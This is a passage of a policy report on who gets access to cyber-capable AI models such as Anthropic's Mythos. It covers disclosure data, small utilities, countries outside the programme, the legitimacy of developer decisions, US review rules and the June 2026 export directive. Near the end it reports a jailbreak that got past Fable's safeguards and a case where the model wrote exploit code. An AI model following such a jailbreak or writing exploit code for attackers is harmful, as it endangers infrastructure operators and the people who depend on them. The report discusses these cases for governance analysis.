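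Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers, who search other companies' products for flaws, often for a reward. None had Mythos. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They were as likely to be active as before. Some of the benefit probably reached vendors without Mythos, because their code got more attention from experienced researchers. But the numbers are small. For these researchers, the fall in Glasswing reports amounted to about one flaw fewer every two years, and part of it may continue a decline that began in 2025. Overall, outsiders' reports to the Glasswing firms tripled, mostly because of newcomers.

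Publishing more flaws could also have led to more attacks. Relative to the Chinese firms, the share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. Most of this fall of about two thirds could come from the increase in published flaws rather than from a drop in attacks.

A firm might publish 100 flaws before it has the model and 200 afterwards. At an exploitation rate of 1.4%, attackers exploit 1.4 of the first 100 on average. If no attacker was using the extra 100 flaws, attackers still exploit 1.4, which is 0.7% of 200. The share halves even though the model has prevented no attacks. At 0.5%, the share that Mosk's estimate implies, attackers would exploit 1 of the 200 flaws instead of 1.4, a difference that is very hard to detect when exploitation is this rare.

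His counts fit this explanation. Before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The data can rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms, but not a moderate rise or fall. Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established. He adds that attackers had already developed, before the launch, most of the zero-days they used between April and September. If Mythos is removing flaws before attackers find them, the effect should show up later.

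The study is a working paper by one author. Anthropic chose the firms for their importance, so they may differ from the others in ways that no comparison can correct for. Most of them make software, and the one infrastructure operator among them, JPMorganChase, published no flaws in the period. If a water utility used Mythos to discover a badly configured pump controller, the discovery would not appear in these data, because the public register covers flaws in products and not mistakes in how an operator sets them up.

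Operators have to install the patches, though Mosk has no data on whether they did. Microsoft published about 100 flaws a month before the launch and 592 a month from June to September. Cisco's monthly figure rose from 28 to 75. Working exploit code for the Glasswing firms' flaws also became public about two thirds more often, roughly in step with disclosures. This helps a hospital that updates its machines promptly, but one that falls months behind has more known flaws and faces more ready-made tools for exploiting them. Mosk found no rise in exploitation within three months of publication, but that is too short a time to show what happens to operators who patch more slowly.

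### Operators who could not use the model if they had it

The benefit of defensive AI goes to those who can "access, afford and operate" the best systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Small organisations find operating them hardest. At a panel in June, Vaibhav Garg, who directs cybersecurity research at Comcast, said that a user has to run the model, check which findings are real, decide which are urgent and patch at scale. Many organisations cannot do this, and rural and small telecommunications companies struggle most, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026).

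The panel disagreed about how to grant access. Garg feared that if companies alone decide, they may leave out organisations that infrastructure depends on, and he wanted a public and transparent process. Amy Robertson of the defence contractor MITRE stressed that whoever gets early access must be able to act on the findings and share what they learn. Her criterion favours large vendors, as would most ways of getting flaws fixed quickly, and it leaves small operators dependent on how much those vendors share.

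Small water utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who cover several jobs and rely heavily on contractors, a former White House cyber official told a conference covered in MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026). Automation has also made some plants dependent on their networks. Remote and automated controls let the city treatment plant in Concord, New Hampshire, run with less than half the staff it would need offline, according to NHPR's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH’s water suppliers* (2026). Such a plant has few people to spare for reviewing an AI model's findings, or for working the valves by hand if an attack succeeds. The regional hospitals that Mussington described are in a similar position. If a model reported a flaw in a patient monitor, someone would still have to check with the manufacturer before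 changing anything.

Some known attacks on small water systems needed no advanced model. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a personal newsletter that draws on official reports, describes an attack in November 2023 on a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The station's controller was on the open internet and still had the factory password, widely reported to be 1111. Either Mythos or a one-page checklist could have warned Aliquippa about the password. The attackers compromised at least 75 controllers of that make in the United States, at least 34 of them at water and wastewater systems. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency said that over 70% of the water systems it had recently inspected violated basic security requirements.

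These cases are from before April 2026, and attackers with better models may no longer need such an easy way in. NHPR reported that attackers hit water systems in at least 12 states in July 2026, and that the US government tentatively blamed Iran. Even so, a lack of staff currently harms the smallest utilities more than the lack of a model does, and giving them access would not fix that. A regional telecommunications company with its own security engineers, by contrast, could start using the model the day it got access.

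*The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) proposes stronger defences for large water utilities and hands-on help for small ones, with federal support for both. Project Watershed 250, which the governor of Texas and the US national cyber director launched in August, offers water utilities free assessments, defensive tools and help with repairs. DEF CON Franklin, a civil-society initiative, is seeking charitable grants to pay security companies to protect rural water systems. Geller (2026), in *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*, reports that its founder thinks the federal government will eventually have to step in.

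One objection is that AI could make up for missing staff. Gorsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, observes that a tool that lets one person do a team's work is most valuable where teams are hardest to recruit, but adds that these places are also the least able to use it. Customers have less work to do if a product returns finished fixes instead of a list of flaws. Someone still has to test each fix on real equipment, so a contractor who has the model and serves fifty utilities may help each of them more than giving each utility its own login would.

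### Countries outside the programme

Governments can also lack the model, the capacity to use it, or both. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that by early June 2026, Britain's AISI had tested Mythos Preview and Anthropic had offered it to the EU, but most other governments had no access. It warned that most governments, central banks and other organisations could come to depend on US firms for their cybersecurity.

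The EU has plenty of specialists, so its experience shows what happens when defenders lack only the model. OpenAI gave the EU access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. Anthropic told Brussels that it needed permission from the US government, which generally opposed sharing Mythos with foreign governments, according to CNBC's sources, cited in Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*. In late May Anthropic proposed access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the two sides then had to settle the terms, including how much of European systems Anthropic could see while ENISA used the model. White House restrictions on foreign access slowed the talks further.

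On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. This was three months after selected partners received the model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), and five months after Glasswing launched. ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1. Neither did AISI, according to an unnamed source in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

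Open-weight models follow so closely that five months of negotiation can use up most of a defender's lead. It is harder to say what Europe lost in practice, because ENISA does not run power grids or hospitals and there is no public evidence of an attack that earlier access would have stopped. The clearest loss was that the agency could not test the model and warn European operators about the threat it might pose to them.

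Chatham House saw two options for what it called middle powers, countries that will not build such models themselves. One is to align with the United States or China and offer a developer data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access, though this does not guarantee the best models in a crisis. Chatham House preferred the other option, which is to act together. Countries could share warnings through the existing network of government AI institutes, prepare joint emergency teams and bargain as a bloc, since the developers want trusting customers and stable markets. The EU's later experience only partly supports this advice. The bloc of 27 countries got access, but late and to an older version, because it had to satisfy Washington as well as Anthropic.

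African countries often lack both access to the model and the means to use it. Gorsky found no African government, operator or university among Glasswing's known members. He wrongly dates the partners' access to autumn 2025 and counts ENISA as a member months too early, but neither error affects his capacity figures. The latest national counts, from 2023, are 8,352 cybersecurity professionals in Nigeria and 482,985 in the United States. Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, and almost 600 million Africans have no electricity.

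Training staff and building power stations take years, but Gorsky cites Anthropic's forecast that other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months, some perhaps without safeguards. He therefore recommends measures that could work within that time, such as joining international schemes for sharing threat information and opening negotiations with the developers. Anthropic's decision in October to accept applications may have made negotiating easier for operators in countries it serves, if they can document a qualified security team.

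Even a well-staffed African operator with its own access to Mythos would still depend on Huawei to issue patches for any Huawei equipment it uses. Huawei built an estimated 70% of the continent's 4G networks, Gorsky reports, and Anthropic bars Huawei from its models. In Mosk's data, Huawei published about 19 flaws a month before Glasswing and 12 a month from June to September, while Cisco's figure nearly tripled. Fewer published flaws do not prove that Huawei's equipment is less secure, because Chinese law affects what vendors disclose and nobody knows how many flaws remain. But if Mythos helps Cisco find and repair flaws that Huawei misses, a telephone company in Ethiopia that runs on Huawei equipment will keep using the flawed software.

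## Whether a company has the right to make these decisions

Anthropic's decision to admit Cisco and bar Huawei affected the security of telephone networks in countries whose people had no part in it. Anthropic could do this because it owns the model and controls who can log in. A separate question is whether it had legitimacy, meaning the right to make decisions that bind or seriously affect others.

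### What legitimacy means

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses the sociological sense. He points out that social media let far more people publish but still provoked a long dispute over why a few firms should set the rules for speech. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* finds that voters' hostility to AI reflects a similar feeling that companies are taking over the state's powers out of public view. Voters could be wrong about that, so their feeling does not settle whether Anthropic has the right to make these decisions. It still has practical effects, because a utility that rejects a developer's authority is less likely to let that developer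 see inside its network.

Legitimacy in the normative sense is the right to rule, which differs from both power and legality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes legitimate authority, which has this right, from effective authority, which people in fact obey. Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that an international body is legitimate simply because states lawfully created it, since many of those states abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. Similarly, the fact that a company can lawfully turn away a hospital doesn't establish that its decision is legitimate. Legitimacy doesn't require perfect justice, however. People disagree about what justice demands, and few institutions could work if everyone supported only those that met their own standard.

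A legitimate decision gives people a reason to respect it even when they think it is mistaken. Suppose Anthropic refuses a water utility access, and an employee of an approved security firm offers the utility his login. The utility has ordinary reasons to decline, such as the risk that the login leaks. If Anthropic had the right to make the decision, and not just the power, the utility has a further reason to decline, however bad it thinks the decision was.

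Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which set rules across borders without a world electorate to authorise them. A developer's access programme does the same, though no treaty created it. Keohane later adapted the standards to places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public.

Rationing in health care is a closer parallel. Norman Daniels and James Sabin devised a framework, called accountability for reasonableness, for managed care in the United States, where health plans decide which treatments to pay for. *Adoption of an innovation to repair aortic aneurysms at a Canadian hospital* lists its four conditions. Decisions must rest on reasons that fair-minded people accept as relevant, the reasons must be public, people must be able to challenge the decisions, and someone must make sure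 that the first three conditions are met.

### Five tests

Together, these two accounts give five tests for anyone deciding who gets a cyber-capable model: they must be authorised to decide, be competent, act even-handedly, publish their reasons and give people a way to challenge their decisions.

Authorisation means that the people affected, or a body that acts for them, gave the decision-maker its power. Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states, though they do not think consent alone is enough. When the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves a security standard for the power grid, it acts under a law that an elected legislature passed and can repeal. No such law gave Anthropic the power to decide which grid operators may use Mythos. The US government now shares in decisions on Specialized Access, which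 gives those decisions some authorisation from Americans but none from anyone else.

A competent institution delivers the benefits that justify its existence, and Buchanan and Keohane doubt its claim to legitimacy if a feasible alternative would do much better. Governing AI that affects critical infrastructure competently requires knowledge of both the model and the infrastructure. A developer may be excellent at spotting malicious prompts but not know which of two substations supplies a hospital.

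An even-handed decision-maker treats like cases alike and follows its own rules. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's finding that the IMF in the 1990s was more lenient with borrowers that had rich and powerful patrons. A case from June 2026 needs the same scrutiny. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept their access to the Mythos preview after a US export order shut down other versions, while the EU's cybersecurity agency was cut off. There may have been a good reason for the difference, but a European grid operator would need to hear it before accepting the result.

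A developer's published reasons for granting or refusing access matter because, as Buchanan and Keohane argue, outsiders are entitled to assume the worst about an institution that withholds information. They compare such an institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. A developer could keep its users' names secret for security and still publish its criteria and the number and kinds of applicants it refused. A rural electric cooperative could then work out whether it was refused because of its weak security or its small size.

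Finally, those affected need a way to challenge a decision, preferably before someone other than the person who made it. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. A hospital halfway through checking its patient monitors would have had nobody to appeal to. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, makes a similar complaint about the principles Anthropic wrote for its models. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, it objects that Anthropic promises Claude will mean well but gives users no way to object when it does not protect them.

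An institution can partly pass the five tests. Buchanan and Keohane say that its claim grows stronger as it meets more of their substantive conditions and meets them better, but that it must at least not persist in violating basic human rights. The five tests leave out Daniels and Sabin's enforcement condition because it concerns accountability, meaning who can impose consequences on the decision-maker. According to *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, voluntary regulation can satisfy the condition, but a company can abandon voluntary rules when they become expensive, so an operator has less reason to rely on them.

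### The case for the developer

The case for letting Anthropic or OpenAI decide has five premises: the company made the model, it knows the risk best, delay is dangerous, no public body was ready, and property rights let a company choose its customers. These premises support different amounts of authority.

Building Mythos gives Anthropic duties to the people the model endangers but no authority over them, even if it seems natural for a company to control what it made. The maker of a toxic gas, for example, has to store it safely but does not get to decide which towns receive gas masks. Keeping the model from attackers does require judging who might be one, which justifies screening applicants for security but not ranking those who pass.

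Critics can make the opposite mistake of assuming that an institution has a duty just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting, which Buchanan and Keohane call "duty dumping". Anthropic does not owe every water utility protection merely because it could provide it, but it is not a bystander either, since its own model added to the danger.

**The company knows the risk best.** The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is justified if people act on the reasons they already have better by following it than by relying on their own judgement. Utilities already have reason to want secure networks. If networks are safer when Anthropic decides who can be trusted with Mythos, then on Raz's view it has a claim to that authority.

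The objection is that the company's knowledge is mainly about its model, and outsiders can learn much of that by testing, as AISI has. The company's record of keeping models secure is also imperfect, since unauthorised users reportedly got into Mythos within weeks of its announcement, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) had already argued that companies are less secure than states and lack adequate mechanisms against misuse. Developers can answer that any regulator would still have to learn about a new model from them. A regulator therefore has to consult the developer, but it can do so without letting the developer decide.

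OpenAI argues that attackers will not wait, so the safest policy is to equip trusted defenders faster than adversaries can adapt. It calls this "controlled acceleration", according to Elly Rostoum's commentary for the think tank CEPA. If a public body took six months to decide who gets access, open-weight models could catch up in that time.

But urgency is a reason to decide quickly, whoever decides. Developers also control part of the timetable. OpenAI delayed Astra while it worked on safeguards, and could have used the delay to ask governments which operators to protect first. Developers would answer that they cannot make their rivals wait. If so, that supports making a quick provisional choice that someone else can revise later.

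Just Security pointed out that in April 2026 no regulator could have required Anthropic to hold Mythos back or stopped it from releasing the model. Rostoum describes Anthropic as behaving like a regulator because government had left that role unfilled. *The Mythos Paradox*, a commentator's blog post, argues that Anthropic chose the most responsible option open to it, given its legal fight with the US government and the lack of any official channel for such a model.

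But the absence of a regulator does not give a company permission. CISA and the NCSC could not have licensed the model, but they already worked with infrastructure operators and could have suggested which ones needed help most. Anthropic might reply that advice from a hostile government was hard to get or trust. That excuse was stronger in April than in October, when Anthropic began reviewing applications for Specialized Access with the same government.

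**Property rights let a company choose its customers.** Companies may normally refuse to sell for almost any reason, and nobody has a general right to buy a tool for breaking into computers. But the US government challenged this premise when Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the military from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the government held that a company's usage policy cannot override the state's own judgement of what is lawful. In February 2026 the President ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's systems.

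The government was a customer in that dispute and wanted fewer limits on itself, so its assertion does not prove that Anthropic lacked the right to refuse. A water utility has a better objection. Someone a shop turns away is usually no worse off than if the shop had never existed, but a utility that Anthropic turns away still faces whatever danger Mythos and its imitators create. Property rights allow the company to refuse lawfully, but they give the utility no reason to see the refusal as more than a business decision.

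Together, the premises make a decent case for letting a developer withhold a dangerous model, screen out risky applicants and temporarily make urgent choices. They give much less support for letting it decide indefinitely whose infrastructure gets priority.

### The case against the developer

Choosing who can defend a power grid is political because it settles whose safety comes first. Someone had to decide which systems were important, even if Anthropic could say that it ranked nobody and simply gave the model to competent defenders of those systems. To an American company, the obvious candidates are the makers of software that American businesses use. A citizen of a smaller country may think her own government's cyber agency has the better claim, even if it protects fewer people. More technical expertise would not settle that disagreement, and nobody authorised Anthropic's staff to settle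 it.

Better procedures would not authorise a company to make these decisions either. Abiri gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, whose reasoned rulings can make Meta's decisions about online speech less arbitrary but cannot justify Meta's power over speech in the first place. Likewise, if Anthropic published every criterion and paid for an independent appeals panel, the utilities it refused would be much better off, but the company would still have given itself the job of deciding.

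*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that neither openness nor serious thought gives a company democratic authority. This is its response to the claim that someone has to decide and Anthropic is at least deciding thoughtfully. The article is about the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude, but the argument applies at least as strongly to decisions about access, where the company has been less open.

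Anthropic publicly accepts much of this standard. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that a constant theme of his essays was the need for AI "to be governed by legitimate democratic processes" (quoted in Lovely, 2026, *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*). According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Claude's principles include refusing to help concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's request. Buchanan and Keohane would see a problem if the company's conduct persistently and seriously departed from these professed aims. Amodei could say that he wants democratic processes and is waiting for somebody to create them, which is consistent as long as Anthropic gives up control once they exist.

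This case is also weak in one respect, because it shows that Anthropic lacks authorisation without showing who could provide it for everyone affected. Glasswing's partners sell software all over the world, and there is no world electorate. The US government could authorise the company on behalf of Americans, but it also wants these models for its own intelligence agencies. Buchanan and Keohane do not require global democracy, because the conditions for it do not exist. On their view, a company must still give reasons and hear challenges from people abroad, even without a perfect authority.

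#### Concentration of power

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) opposes restricting access to AI models, whoever controls the restrictions. It argues that closed releases and export controls give AI's benefits to a few companies and US agencies and leave everyone else relying on systems that nobody has strengthened. Money and attention spent on keeping attackers away from models are not available for patching. The Trump administration, for instance, proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027. The think tank prefers open models and stronger infrastructure.

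Its warning about power is more convincing than its remedy. In the model built by Landolt and colleagues, open release helped attackers more than defenders. The firms with early access to Mythos also published many more flaws. Restricting a model is compatible with strengthening water utilities, and Glasswing did not require the proposed cut to CISA. But the restriction gave one company unusual knowledge. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that a private company now held powerful zero-day exploits for almost every well-known software project. That company and every partner with access are obvious targets for theft. *The Mythos Paradox* argues that a foreign intelligence service would find it much easier to attack a mid-sized partner than Anthropic.

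#### Commercial incentives

A developer that chooses who gets protection also chooses among possible customers. Admitting a large software firm may bring in years of revenue, while admitting a village water board brings in almost none and takes up staff time. This difference can influence the choice even if everyone at the company acts in good faith. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, object that Anthropic turned to a handpicked group. They also want places for workers and watchdogs, and these people would at least have no sales targets to meet.

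In Anthropic's defence, it gave up immediate sales by keeping Mythos off the general market, and it gave its partners credits towards their use of the model. A company that cared only about this year's revenue would probably not have done that. But credits can also turn partners into long-term customers, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more. Abiri describes social media platforms as too concerned with profit for the public to believe they act in its interest. A developer that sells its models invites the same suspicion, and if it hides the evidence, it could deserve that suspicion even while acting well.

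### Two utilities and one place

Suppose two electricity companies apply for access to the same AI model and the developer can accept only one. The larger company supplies a city of two million people and already pays the developer for other products. The smaller has 60,000 customers, including the only hospital in a large rural region. Both meet the security requirements.

Fair-minded people could disagree about whether the city or the rural region should come first. The city has more people, and its company probably has more staff to act on the findings. An outage in the rural region could kill patients within hours, and its smaller company has fewer other ways to protect itself. Fair-minded people would not, however, accept payment as a reason to put the city first. The developer could argue that revenue pays for safeguards that protect everyone, but by that reasoning the richer applicant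 would always win.

Intensive-care units face similar choices when they have more patients than beds. *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge* reports Daniels's view that when people cannot agree on the principles of distribution, the decision's legitimacy has to come from a fair process. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* explains that he wants those who lose out to still be able to accept the moral authority of whoever decided. The rural company might accept defeat if the developer had announced beforehand that population would count most, kept payment records from the reviewers and allowed an outside appeal. A two-line refusal would give it no reason to do so, especially if it later learned that the winner was one of the developer's customers.

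The developer could do all of that by itself, and it would then do well on four of the five tests. But it could not provide authority for the rule that population counts most. Its knowledge of the model helps it judge which company can keep the model secure, but not how to weigh a hospital against a city. Its property rights don't justify the rule either, because they would equally allow it to decide by tossing a coin.

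The case against the developer is not conclusive either. An elected government might pick the city because more voters live there, and if it took six months to decide, both companies would go without for that time. Authorisation determines who may choose between the two companies. If both are in the same country, patients in the rural region can at least vote against a government that chose badly.

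Unlike a hospital bed, a model can also be shared by many users. Access is scarce because computing power, engineers and vetting staff are limited, and because every new user adds some risk of a leak. A developer choosing between two networks could sometimes help both by having one approved contractor examine them. It ought to try that before claiming it had to leave one out.

### Good outcomes and emergencies

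Suppose the developer picks the city for its money, and the city's engineers then find a flaw that would have blacked out three states. That would be an excellent outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Thomas Hobbes held that a ruler stays legitimate as long as he protects his subjects. But Bernard Williams thought that a legitimate state must both provide security and justify how it does so.

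Williams's view fits this case better. The rural company had to decide whether to accept the refusal before anyone knew how things would turn out, and the same careless selection with worse luck could have left a hospital without power. Results still matter, because an access programme that never fixed anything would have no claim at all. The rise in published flaws at firms with Mythos is therefore evidence of competence, but it doesn't show who authorised the selection. Just Security describes the public as relieved rather than protected, since the next company with such a model may choose differently.

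Emergencies give the developer its best argument. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution can sometimes count as legitimate even if it fails some of their substantive conditions, provided that there is no feasible alternative, doing without it would be bad enough, and there is reason to believe it can and will correct its faults. They do not say that this exception covers a lack of authorisation, so applying it to Anthropic extends it in the company's favour.

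Even so, Anthropic came close to meeting these conditions in April 2026. No public body could take over the decision in time, and both open release and complete secrecy looked worse for defenders. The Stimson Center opposes restriction as a lasting policy but concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. It worries that less friendly companies could exploit the precedent.

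Anthropic's willingness to correct the faults is less clear. In October it published criteria and opened applications, and both were improvements. But Glasswing's members, who were chosen in a hurry, kept the widest access without a new review, and rejected applicants still could not appeal to anyone outside the company.

The emergency also has no obvious end. Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, Astra was in use by September, and GPT-6.2 Astra had outperformed it by December. If every stronger model counts as a new emergency, a temporary power lasts as long as models keep improving. Gantt (2026) warns in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* that private terms can become a brittle de facto substitute for law. He writes that seven AI companies promised the White House in 2023 to test powerful models before release, and that most had quietly retreated from that promise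 by 2025.

A fixed end date would not solve this on its own, because if Anthropic's authority lapsed and nobody took over, the model would go to everyone or to no one. It makes more sense for the company's claim to that authority to shrink as others become able to do parts of the job. This can start before a new licensing law passes, since a cyber agency can advise on which utilities' failure would do the most harm well before it can judge a model. Eight months after Glasswing launched, Anthropic alone still decided who got Defense Access and Red Team Access.

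## Government review, restriction and withdrawal of models

An elected government has the authorisation that Anthropic and OpenAI lack, at least over its own citizens. Yet the United States, home to both companies, has no law requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model. The executive branch has instead used Executive Order 14409 to invite developers to show the government their strongest models before other partners get them. In June 2026, the Commerce Department also shut down two models using export law, which Congress wrote mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals.

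### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Officials were intervening before the order was issued. In April, the White House blocked a planned expansion of Project Glasswing, according to press reports. In May, CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, as it already did with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and developers often give it versions with weakened safeguards or none, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

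President Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the signing. That draft gave the government 90 days of access to a new model, while the order he signed on 2 June allows 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic announced its June expansion of Glasswing the day he signed the order.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), starts by requiring several agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process", a secret way of measuring how well a model can hack. They must also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes the decision after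 consulting CISA and White House advisers. Read strictly, this provision lets the director decide only the threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* interprets it as also covering the final decision on each model.

A developer may then ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the government. The government would therefore get access before Cisco or a power company, although press reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. If open-weight rivals are only four to seven months behind, a 30-day review could use up a good part of the defenders' lead.

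The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models "where appropriate". Glasswing's launch list had no operators of that kind. But the order does not name the agencies that know those operators best, the Department of Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency and the health department, among those that will set the threshold and design the framework. They can take part only under a general phrase about other agencies.

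The text makes the review voluntary, and one clause states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Some press accounts call the review mandatory. Some of the confusion may come from an early unsigned draft that, according to Tom's Hardware, would have made it compulsory.

Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the NSA can assess a model whether or not its developer cooperates, and tells the developer the result only "as appropriate". The article quotes Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, as saying that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all". He is right, but the order imposes no duties on the developer of a labelled model. A developer could learn that its model was covered, decline to share it and release it the next day without violating the order.

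### What agencies have done with it

The order gave agencies until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the voluntary framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House went through a draft of the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on 4 August, and had no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The second answer would matter a lot to ENISA, which waited months for Mythos.

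The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how review worked before the framework was ready. OpenAI had planned an open launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that OpenAI released only a limited preview on 26 June, at the government's request, and got clearance for a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" with the government which partners were taking part, but Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the government had approved the partners. A hospital left off the list could not tell whether to complain to OpenAI or the government without knowing which account is right.

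Other steps have been less concrete. The White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to report to him within 120 days. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter covers whether AI labs should be legally required to tell the government about breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

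### Should the threshold be secret?

The White House has not explained why it keeps the framework from the public. There are reasonable arguments for keeping at least the tests secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold, and the tasks might include unpatched flaws. A detailed benchmark might also show foreign intelligence services which attacks American officials fear most.

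But secrecy has drawbacks for developers and the public. *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that a company may not know in advance whether its model meets the threshold, and that the public can't comment on the criteria, as it usually could on a federal standard. A foreign developer would have to hand its model to an American spy agency to find out whether it meets the threshold. Even at American labs, most employees lack the security clearances to read classified rules, according to a comment in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*.

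Secret rules also favour the companies that have seen them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published. Operators are even worse off. An electricity regulator that wanted every grid company to rehearse an attack by a covered model would have no public definition of "covered model" to put in the rule.

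Most of these objections would disappear if the government kept only the test tasks secret. OpenAI has published the wording of its Critical threshold, and AISI describes its cyber ranges in public without releasing them. A company can do little to game a general description of a dangerous capability. There is even less reason to hide the rest of the framework, such as how officials choose trusted partners, because the White House has already shown a draft to the companies the framework is supposed to apply to.

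### The export directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

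Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, although the letter did not order a shutdown for Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed on.

#### What the government stated

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but had not explained which of those uses the models made possible.

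David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest early defence of the export controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the administration, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and it imposed export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

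In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, answered questions in Congress. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call, and he would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

#### What Anthropic inferred

On 12 June Anthropic had to infer the reason for the order from only verbal government evidence and a report it believed was the order's basis. It concluded that the concern was a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. The statement mentioned no earlier request to fix or withdraw the model.

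By the end of the month, Anthropic had confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. It also disclosed that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic reported that every model it tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

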